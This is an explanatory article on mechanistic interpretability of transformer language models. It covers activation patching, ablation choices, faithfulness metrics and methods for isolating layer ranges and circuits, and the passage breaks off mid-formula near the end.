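# Analysing part of a transformer: isolating layers and circuits, and what it costs in large language models

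## How a transformer computes, and what counts as a part of it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights and produces no explanation of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain them by tracing an output back through the computations inside the model.

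A whole model is usually too large to trace at once, so researchers study a part of it, such as a few layers or a small set of units, and use what they find to draw conclusions about the whole. How reliable those conclusions are depends on how the parts of a transformer connect.

### From tokens to a prediction

A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The cuts can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". An embedding table then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The model keeps one vector for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the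 vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

The residual stream is the vector the model keeps for each position. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer is one transformer block: an attention part followed by an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron", a simple feed-forward network). If h is the residual stream on arrival at the layer, the two parts act in turn:

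h′ = h + Attn(h)

output = h′ + MLP(h′)

Put g(h) for everything the layer adds, which is Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)), and the update becomes

output = h + g(h)

So a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Applying the same rule from the first layer to the last gives the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat as central to the whole field:

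final stream = embedding + g₁(h₀) + g₂(h₁) + … + g_L(h_{L−1})

Here h₀ is the embedding and h₁ is the stream after the first layer. The unembedding is linear, so each logit also splits into one term per contribution, up to the normalisation step described next. But the terms are not independent, because the second layer computes g₂ from h₁, which includes g₁. Changing the first layer's contribution therefore changes the second's too.

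The formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part uses it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat the scale as constant for a given input and fold the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights. This is an approximation, because an experiment that alters the stream also alters the scale.

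### Attention heads and MLPs

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs are added together. A component is one attention head or one MLP. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the residual stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it.

Heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. For position i, a head computes

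head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W_V W_O

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the sum runs over all positions up to and including i, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to one. The formula has two halves that one can study separately.

The query-key part determines which positions the head attends to by setting the weights aᵢⱼ. One matrix turns the stream at position i into a query vector, and another turns the stream at each position j into a key vector. The better the query matches a key, the larger the weight on that position. The output-value part, the product W_V W_O, determines which content the head takes from position j and in what form it adds that content at position i.

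A flaw that Elhage and colleagues found in very small models illustrates the split between a head's query-key and output-value parts. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The query-key part links both "in" and "at" back to "keep". The output-value part depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came last.

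An MLP processes each position separately. Its first matrix expands the stream vector, typically to four times its width. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry, and a second matrix projects the result back. Each entry of the wide vector is a neuron with a fixed output vector, which the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to how active the neuron is. In rough terms, Barez and colleagues describe heads as routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as transforming it and often retrieving facts.

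### The model as a graph

Each component's input is a sum, and each term of that sum comes from one earlier component or from the embedding. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computational graph, with components as nodes and an edge for what each one passes to a later one. An experimenter can change a single edge by subtracting head A's contribution from head B's input and adding another vector in its place, while leaving the input of every other component as it was.

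A toy model with two layers, each with two heads and one MLP, has a graph of eight nodes, including one for the embedding and one for the output. Heads in the same layer do not feed each other, but every node has an edge to each later node, which makes 26 edges. With four such layers, the graph has 87 edges.

Edges can connect distant layers as easily as neighbouring ones. A vector that layer 3 writes stays in the residual stream until a later component writes its negative, so layer 40 can read it directly. Elhage and colleagues describe such a link with virtual weights, which are the product of the earlier layer's write matrix and the later layer's read matrix. A large product means that the later layer could pick up the earlier one's output, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it uses that output on real text.

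Components must also share the stream's dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, according to the same paper, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber those dimensions by a hundred to one, so a vector recorded there mixes the outputs of a great many components.

Any part of a transformer therefore receives input shaped by components outside it and produces output that other components use.

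Newer designs vary the components without changing this logic. In Llama 3, Meta's open-weight family, groups of heads share their keys and values. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has many alternative MLPs in a layer and sends each token through only a few. A change to the residual stream itself matters more. The next DeepSeek model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), carries several residual streams side by side and mixes them at every step using learned matrices. *GHC* (2026) mentions several other recent large models that use a simpler version without the mixing.

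Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two streams at a time to zero, and then restored one of the two. When streams 0 and 1 were both zeroed, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage to the model's predictions on average, and restoring stream 1 undid 59%. The model could depend more on one stream than another even when their contents looked similar. The percentages come from one small model, but any method that assumes one residual vector per position at each layer needs adapting before it is used on a multi-stream model.

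### The kinds of part that researchers study

The simplest part is a layer range, which is a run of consecutive layers. Layers receive everything from earlier layers through the residual stream, so the vectors entering the range's first layer, taken across all positions, are its complete input. Each vector is a sum, however, so it doesn't show what each earlier component contributed. The range also includes every head and MLP in its layers, even those unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

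A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that researchers claim carries out a specific behaviour, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. Work on circuits of components looks for a small set of heads and MLPs that can reproduce the behaviour by themselves over a whole dataset of prompts. Each component in the circuit reads from a residual stream that components outside the circuit have also written to, so the researcher has to decide what to replace those outside contributions with.

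The third kind of part is also a circuit, but its nodes are learned features. A feature is a direction in activation space (the space of the model's internal vectors) that an auxiliary model has learned. It is active on few inputs and often has a meaning one can describe, such as "the text is about Texas". The auxiliary model may be a transcoder, which imitates an MLP's output with features. The analysis usually produces an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads and neurons as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. One can therefore dispute a feature, but not that a given head exists.

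Researchers long thought neurons a poor unit of analysis, even though the model already contains them, because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Such a neuron has no single meaning that could be used to label a node in the graph.

Recent evidence has weakened this objection. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where the verb must agree with its subject. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form almost completely, and circuits of learned features were no smaller. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations, inside the MLP, were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the individual dimensions of the MLP's output. Verb agreement is an easy case, but the researchers also used the method to trace a two-step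 question, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. The choice of unit is still far from settled, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to divide a network into interpretable parts as its first problem.

A part can also be a set of individual weights drawn from any of these. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) presents a software library that freezes a trained model and learns a mask of ones and zeros over its weights or neurons. The mask switches off everything a chosen task does not need, and a penalty on the mask's size keeps the remainder small. The paper tests this on a two-layer model that had learned both addition and multiplication. The masks for the two tasks overlapped almost entirely in the first layer's MLP and very little in the second layer's.

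In their vocabulary, a subnetwork is any portion of a model that someone studies on its own, and it counts as a circuit only if it performs some function. A mask alone identifies a subnetwork but doesn't show that the subnetwork is a circuit.

### Ablation and activation patching

Two interventions recur in nearly every method for finding or testing a part.

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. The crudest choice is a vector of zeros, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the model into states it never reaches on real text, which makes the resulting damage poor evidence about the component. A common alternative is the component's average output over many prompts, which keeps the residual stream closer to its usual range. If the model's behaviour persists after the ablation, the component was probably not needed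 for it, or another part of the model made up for the loss.

In activation patching, the researcher records an internal value while the model processes one prompt, then inserts it at the same place while the model processes another. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, moving the output of a single MLP from one run to the other changes the answer from "Italy" to "France". A patch therefore shows how much of the difference between two prompts passes through a component, unlike an ablation, which shows what the model loses without the component's information.

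After either intervention, all later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. The measured effect therefore includes the changes in those outputs, and in some models later components partly compensate for a removed one.

This is why the first thing to check about any partial analysis is whether its finding holds in the whole model. A correct result can still mislead. For example, Barez and colleagues discuss an MLP that retrieves a fact about Paris. The experiment may have found a real causal path but missed others that retrieve the same fact, and it is hard to tell from the path alone whether it would be sufficient. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, lists the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness and completeness among the field's main problems.

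Whether a method is practical also depends on how much compute it needs at the model's size. According to the same review, most methods are largely limited to small or simplified models, and the toy graph above shows one reason. Testing each edge separately takes one run of the model per edge, so a single pair of prompts needs 26 runs with two layers and 87 with four. A larger model has more edges to test, and each run takes more compute.

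## Choosing the behaviour, the comparison prompts and the measure

Before isolating anything, a researcher has to decide which behaviour to explain, which prompts to compare, how to score the model's output, and what to replace the removed activations with. Each choice affects which components appear to matter.

The most studied example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task and traced it to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The task suits this kind of work because the answer is a single token, there is one obvious wrong answer, and a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard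 the one that appears twice, and output the other.

The model must also be able to do the task, and how well GPT-2 small does it depends on the measure. Over 100,000 prompts, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, probably because the right name has to beat every other token in that test, not just the other name.

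Many researchers then drop the prompts that the model gets wrong. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied whether models expect a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing or event after "The bridge was flooded by the". They kept only the prompt pairs on which the model had the right preference for both prompts. These made up between 45% and 50% of the pairs for each of four models. Filtering leaves a clear effect to trace, but the resulting circuit describes only how the model handles prompts it gets right.

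### What each comparison prompt isolates

A component that treats both prompts alike does not show up in activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways to corrupt an indirect-object prompt. Applied to the running example, they look like this:

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave a drink to | The answer is now John, the second name | The identity and position of the indirect object |
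| When John and Mary …, Mary gave a drink to | The answer is now John, but still the first name | The identity of the indirect object, not its position |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave a drink to | The names, but not the structure | Where the model represents the names |
| When Mary and John …, Alice gave a drink to | No name appears twice | How the model handles the repeated name |
| When Alice and Bob …, Charlie gave a drink to | All the names, and no name appears twice | All the components that matter for the task |

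The next word should still be a name in all five sentences, so none of them can show how the model works that out. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and broad ones for confirming a circuit.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the choice of comparison prompt can change which heads patching finds. They first changed the second "John" to "Mary", as in the top row, and patched one head at a time. Using logit difference as the measure, they found three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three "name mover" heads that copy the answer to the output. They then left the second "John" alone and replaced the first two names with random ones. This found all three name movers but none of the other four heads.

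One can also skip the second prompt and add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a matching prompt is available, because noise produces internal states that don't occur on real text. In GPT-2 small, the name movers normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When a larger model recalled facts, noise made the most important MLP layers stand out two to five times as strongly as changing the words did. In arithmetic, however, changing the numbers sometimes gave the sharper result, so there is no simple way to correct for the choice of method.

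The researcher must also choose which run receives the patch. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which ones are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows which ones are necessary to keep it. If the answer requires two heads together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but corrupting either one destroys the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings back the answer, and corrupting only one has no effect because the other still supplies it.

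### Scoring the output

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change this difference, which is why Zhang and Nanda recommend it for finding the components that affect which of the two names gets the higher logit. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the model would produce a name at all. The difference can also rise because the logit of "John" fell while that of "Mary" stayed the same.

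The probability of "Mary" is easier to interpret, but it can't fall below zero, which makes it harder to detect components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on this task. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which lowered the original answer's probability to 0.03 on average. Patching in a harmful head could then lower it by at most another 0.03, and a head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, so it was missed when they measured probability, but both were detected when they measured the logit difference.

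In their experiments on factual recall, using probability as the measure also exaggerated the importance of MLPs at the subject's last token. Their total effect was 4.33 times that of MLPs at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

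D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σₜ P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. KL divergence detects changes that the other two measures miss, but alone it doesn't show whether the probability of "Mary", "John" or an unrelated word has changed.

When a behaviour has no single right answer, the measure can compare groups of words. In their study of living and non-living nouns, Punzo and colleagues took the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people and subtracted that of a similar number of nouns for things and events. Averaging keeps one favoured word from dominating the score, but it also hides which words changed.

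### Choosing a replacement value

Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They instead used the mean output over prompts with the same sentence template but three unrelated names. This mean keeps information the prompts share, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name, but removes information about which name it is. Averaging over the task's own prompts would have kept too much information, because they all contain a repeated name.

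The replacement value therefore helps to define the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and means if it should include only the choice between names. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a program compiled it into the weights. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge is left out of the circuit when its value is taken from another prompt, because nothing changes, but included when its value is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the positions.

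A value from another prompt has the advantage of being one that the model really produces. But it also carries information about that other prompt. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, where the model loses information it needs, and spoofing, where the replacement misleads later components. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace component A's output with the constant that does the least harm:

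a* = arg minₐ E[ L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here X is a random prompt from the task, M(X) is the model's normal output, M_A(X, a) is its output with A fixed at a, and L measures the distance between the two outputs. In practice they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than a*. This includes a randomly drawn value, because its expected damage is an average over the constants that could be drawn, and none of those does less damage than a*.

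For the median component on indirect object identification, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as using values from a random other prompt. Li and Janson therefore attribute most of the damage measured by the older methods to spoofing. With 1,000 edges kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation also had 62% less error than the best one under mean ablation. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested. But the error may also be lower because constants fitted to the task can supply whatever its prompts have in common. Constants outside the circuit would then be producing part of the behaviour.

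Mean ablation can be lenient too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a stricter requirement, that the behaviour must persist when a supposedly irrelevant component is set to any value it takes on the model's training text. In early results this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, but the project still used mean ablation.

The choice of replacement values can reverse a comparison between two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same automated search and counts how often the worse circuit gets the better faithfulness score. For one search method on a benchmark of small models, this happened in 8.4% of comparisons when the replacement values came from other prompts and in 51.9% when they were zeros.

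Some findings hold for any reasonable choice of ablation method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every example sum is one too high. Ablating the heads responsible for the off-by-one answers made the model return to ordinary addition, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt.

### Calculating faithfulness

Researchers usually report how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour as a share of the full effect:

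faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Faithfulness is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where clean and corrupted are the whole model's scores on the two prompts. Patched is the score when the circuit carries information from the clean prompt and the rest of the model carries information from the corrupted one. If the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt, 1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 3.4 with the patch, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8. A value above 1 means that the patch moves the score past the clean score, and a negative value means that it moves the score away from the clean score.

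The baseline needs care because a patch can score above zero without restoring any of the right answer. If the corrupted prompt swaps the right and wrong answers of the clean one, the logit difference might go from 3.5 to −3.5. A patch that only removes the preference, leaving a difference of 0, then scores 0.5.

Published scores don't all use this formula. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting a baseline, which would turn the 0.8 above into 0.85. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean a KL divergence, so a perfect score there is 0.

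Miller and colleagues tested how much a single circuit's score depends on the ablation method and the prompts. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for their indirect-object circuit, using mean ablation of whole components at specific token positions. Ablating individual edges instead raised the score substantially, while taking replacement values from other prompts or ablating at every token position lowered it. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific edges at specific positions, gave a median well over 100%. Scores were also lower for prompts that name the recipient first, as the running example does. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, so their scores are not directly comparable.

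### Averaging over prompts

A study normally reports one score for many prompts, and there are two common ways to calculate it. Suppose the full effect (clean minus corrupted) is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, and the circuit's effects are 3.6 and 0.6 respectively.

- The mean of the ratios is (3.6/4.0 + 0.6/0.2) / 2 = (0.9 + 3.0) / 2 = 1.95.
- The ratio of the sums is (3.6 + 0.6) / (4.0 + 0.2) = 1.0.

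The circuit is off by 0.4 on both prompts. The first method exaggerates the error on the prompt with the tiny effect, and the second gives a perfect score because the two errors cancel.

Researchers use both methods. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, as did Arora and colleagues in their work on neuron circuits. Punzo and colleagues averaged the ratios, but they also selected prompt pairs with a full effect above 0.5, which would have excluded the second prompt here. When Miller and colleagues recalculated the indirect-object score as a mean of ratios, it rose substantially, and some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They took the wide spread as a sign that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts.

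Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, offer a milder explanation. Working mainly on subject–verb agreement, they found that extreme scores occurred on prompts where the full effect was close to zero. In one case the score was about 20 away from 1, even though they had built the circuit for that prompt. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on such prompts, so the extreme scores came from dividing by a tiny number.

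Wu and colleagues also found a reason why circuits of a fixed size capture less of a weak effect. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, most of the extra strength comes from the edges that already matter most, so the many minor edges outside the circuit account for a larger share of a weak response. They therefore consider the variation between prompts largely benign, and advise against comparing circuits by their scores on different prompts.

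A good average score can hide prompts on which the circuit fails to match the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.956 for the manual indirect-object circuit, calculated from averaged scores. The circuit kept more than 97% of the model's correct choices but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. It helps to also check, prompt by prompt, how often the circuit and the model choose the same answer.

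The circuit can also change with the prompts used to find it. Wu and colleagues drew several sets of 1,000 prompts from the same larger collection and compared the circuits each set produced. Part of the variation came from the search method. EAP-IG, a widely used method, estimates each edge's importance by moving the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in small steps and averaging the gradients (how sensitive the output is to that edge). It gives each step equal weight, even if the edge's activation changes much more in some steps than in others. Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step. Its circuits overlapped across prompt sets at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

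Rewording the prompts changed the circuits found, even with a better search. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. Averaging over all the templates would blend two mechanisms into one circuit. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there are endless ways to phrase a task. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three tasks, and they compared templates mostly on small models. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, but nobody yet has a principled way to tell in advance which prompts those are.

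## Isolating a range of layers

A range of layers is the easiest part of a transformer to separate from the rest. For a range from layer a to layer b, h_{a−1} is the residual stream entering layer a and h_b is the residual stream after layer b, both at all token positions. Researchers use four main procedures to answer different questions about such a range.

| Procedure | What is held fixed | What is let through | Question it answers |
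|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the range | Everything before layer a | The state h_{a−1}, passed unchanged to layer b + 1; later layers recompute | What does the model lose without these layers? |
| Patch the stream at the entrance or exit | The stream at the chosen positions, set to values from another run | Whatever later layers compute from those values | At which positions does the deciding information sit at this depth? |
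| Cut one layer's influence on a chosen later layer | All other contributions, as recorded in the normal run | The change in the later layer's output, but no further | Which layers use this layer's output directly? |
| Freeze attention patterns, normalisation and MLP outputs | All three, at their values on one prompt | Information carried by the residual stream and the heads' output-value parts | By which routes does a vector at layer a reach layer b? |

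### Skipping layers

To skip the range, the researcher sets h_b equal to h_{a−1} and runs the remaining layers. This zero-ablates everything the range adds, so it has the same risk of producing unnatural internal states. Self-repair, in which later components make up for part of the loss, can also hide what the range did.

Suppose a model's stream is a single number, starting at h = 2. Layer i adds a copy of what it receives, g_i(h) = h, and layer j then adds g_j(h) = max(0, h − 3), so the stream goes from 2 to 4 and then to 5. Without layer i, layer j receives 2 and adds nothing, so the output falls from 5 to 2. Layer i's own contribution accounts for 2 of that loss, and layer j's missing contribution accounts for the other 1. Skipping only layer j lowers the output by 1. Skipping both layers lowers it by 3, which is less than the sum of the two separate losses, 3 + 1 = 4.

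In real models too, the damage from skipping several layers can't be predicted by summing the damage from skipping each one. *Accordion* (2026) compares the damage from removing three, six or nine layers together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The ratio of the joint damage to the sum ranged from about 0.15 to 1.03. It was 0.97 for layers 9 and 10, but 0.47 for layers 10 and 11. Measuring what a range contributes therefore requires skipping the whole range.

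Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried many such changes without retraining, mainly on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from 2023. Skipping one of the first few layers was catastrophic. Skipping a block of middle layers lowered benchmark scores gradually as the block grew, and the 13B and 70B versions declined similarly for the same share of layers skipped.

They then kept the middle layers but changed how they ran:

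- Running them in reverse or random order did less harm than skipping them. The layers could still contribute something useful when their input came from the wrong layer.
- Running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results also did less harm than skipping, judged by the median score over all benchmarks. Scores fell gradually as more layers ran in parallel, except on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On one of these problems the altered model set up the right multiplication but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50.
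- Replacing them all with copies of the central layer did the most harm, even more than leaving them out.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a way of representing information but perform different operations on it. It is less certain how far this applies to other models, because reordering the layers degraded Pythia-6.9B more than Llama 2 or Mistral 7B.

The effect of skipping or rearranging layers also depends on the task. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, report that maths was the exception in all the earlier studies of this that they reviewed. In one of those studies, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but a larger one on maths. Even within a task, the layers a model can do without vary from one input to another. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025)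 describes a search for a separate path through the layers for each input. The paths almost always kept the earliest layers. In smaller models the skipped layers were mostly in a narrow middle region, while in larger ones they were spread across the middle and late layers.

### How much later layers depend on earlier ones

Benchmark scores show how much a skip harms the output, but not which later layers needed the missing one. To find out, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once without layer s, and calculated how much the contribution of each later layer l had changed:

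change in layer l = ‖g_l(h_{l−1}) − g_l(h̄_{l−1})‖ / ‖g_l(h_{l−1})‖

Here h̄ is the stream in the run without layer s, and the double bars denote a vector's length. A value of 0 means layer l adds exactly what it added before layer s was removed. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally.

In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half influenced the layers after them much less than those in the first half did. Yet skipping a late layer affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues infer that the late layers are important but work largely independently, refining the probabilities for the next token.

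A variation of the experiment skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect only on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. The late layers therefore seem to compute little that the model reuses for later tokens.

These results come from only ten maths problems, but the low values are more convincing as maximums than they would be as averages. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The change from one kind of layer to the other came at a similar relative depth in all of them. It came no later on harder problems or in versions trained to reason at length.

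Where this change occurs depends on the measure. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, layers began to reinforce the contents of the residual stream, rather than erase them, about 70% of the way through. Hu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding to an intermediate state to see what the model would predict at that point. These predictions approached the final one only after about 90% of the layers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so "the second half" is too rough a description to use for choosing a range.

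### Patching the stream at the entrance or exit

Patching at a boundary replaces the state of the stream and leaves all the layers in place. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

Patching every position at once is uninformative because it fully restores the clean run's answer at any layer. If all of h_b comes from the clean run, the rest of the computation is the same as in that run.

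Patching one position can show where information moves. In the corrupted version of the earlier prompt about Mary and John, "Mary" replaces the second "John". The researcher copies the clean state at the final "to" into the corrupted run. If copying it at the start of the range has no effect, but copying it at the end changes the answer from "John" to "Mary", the deciding information reached that position within the range. Attention heads must have brought it there, since the final token is the same in both prompts.

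The exit state also contains everything that passed through the range unchanged. To test only what the range itself added, one can transfer its total update instead:

patched h_b = corrupted h_{a−1} + (clean h_b − clean h_{a−1})

The bracketed term is the sum of everything layers a to b wrote in the clean run. Setting it to zero gives the skip described earlier.

For the same reason, a state rich in information is weak evidence of what the layers just before it did. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the states after each layer as inputs for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, the states after some intermediate layer worked better than those after the final layer, by 2% to 16% on average. This is evidence about what the stream contains at that depth, but any earlier layer could have added that information.

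Csordás and colleagues used a related intervention to find out how many layers into a model its answer still depends on each token. They replaced one token's state after one layer with an average state and measured how much the predicted answer changed. On an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B's answer depended on all the tokens until about the middle of the model and very little on any of them after that. Tokens from later steps of the calculation didn't stay important for more layers, which suggests that the model wasn't working through the steps in successive layers. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear. Small models that they trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps, so the transformer design doesn't rule out working through steps this way.

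### Cutting one layer's influence on another

When a researcher skips layer 10, layer 30 may change because it reads layer 10's output directly, or because layers 11 to 29 changed first. To isolate the direct effect, Csordás and colleagues took the normal input of a later layer l, subtracted only what layer s had written, and ran layer l on the result:

input to layer l = h_{l−1} − g_s(h_{s−1})

They compared layer l's output with its normal output, without passing the change on to later layers. Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a map of direct dependence. The map can confirm which of the links suggested by virtual weights the model uses.

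In Llama 3.1 70B, the strong effects on later tokens were confined to a few pairs of layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these pairs implement mechanisms like induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The two layers in a pair were not always near each other, so a range of consecutive layers can easily include only half of a mechanism.

### Freezing the range into a linear map

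The procedures so far show that an effect exists but not the route it took. Tracing routes is simple only in a linear system, where the effects of separate inputs add up. A transformer has three main sources of nonlinearity: the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and the MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, run a model on one prompt, record all three, and treat the recorded values as constants. The map from the stream at one layer to the stream at a later one is then a matrix, the frozen Jacobian. (A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs.)

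For a range of two layers, let A₁ and A₂ be what the heads in each layer do with their patterns and scales frozen, m₁ and m₂ the recorded MLP outputs, and I the identity, which passes the stream on unchanged. Each state here covers all token positions. Then

h₁ = (I + A₁)h₀ + m₁

h₂ = (I + A₂)h₁ + m₂ = (I + A₂)(I + A₁)h₀ + (I + A₂)m₁ + m₂

The frozen Jacobian is the matrix in front of h₀, and multiplying it out gives one term per path:

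(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

The rightmost factor acts first. Information can bypass both layers, go through the heads of layer 1 only, the heads of layer 2 only, or layer 1's heads and then layer 2's. Each A is itself a sum over heads, so the number of paths grows quickly. Ten layers with 12 heads each have 13¹⁰ paths, or about 138 billion, not counting the different token positions. A single backward pass through the frozen model gives the combined effect of all paths on a chosen quantity at the exit, so researchers don't need to list them all.

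The map shows what a head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended there, because the attention pattern is held fixed. It also doesn't show how the vector at the entrance influenced the MLP outputs, because those are treated as constants. Ameisen and colleagues fill this second gap with learned features, which they test by changing a feature's output across a range of layers.

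Researchers can make a range linear in other ways, and the choice affects the result. The ordinary Jacobian freezes nothing and describes how a tiny change at the entrance would affect the exit. In the one-number model, raising h from 2 to 2.1 raises the output from 5 to 5.4, so the ordinary Jacobian is 4. If layer j is an MLP and its output stays frozen at 1, the output rises only to 5.2, so the frozen Jacobian is 2. At h = 1 the model's true output is 2, but extrapolating from h = 2 gives 1 with the ordinary Jacobian and 3 with the frozen one. Both are reliable only close to the input for which they were calculated.

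*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses the ordinary Jacobian of single layers, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in Llama and OLMo, and averages it over 1,000 samples per layer. The calculation runs an isolated copy of the layer on a single token's vector, so the result leaves out everything the attention heads would normally bring from other positions. The "detached" Jacobian in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the MLPs as well as attention and reproduces each layer's output exactly, but it requires a new matrix for every input.

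Once the MLPs are linear too, one can sort the paths by the kind of component they use. With A and M for the linear versions of a layer's attention part and MLP, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) expands a layer's effect on a vector v as

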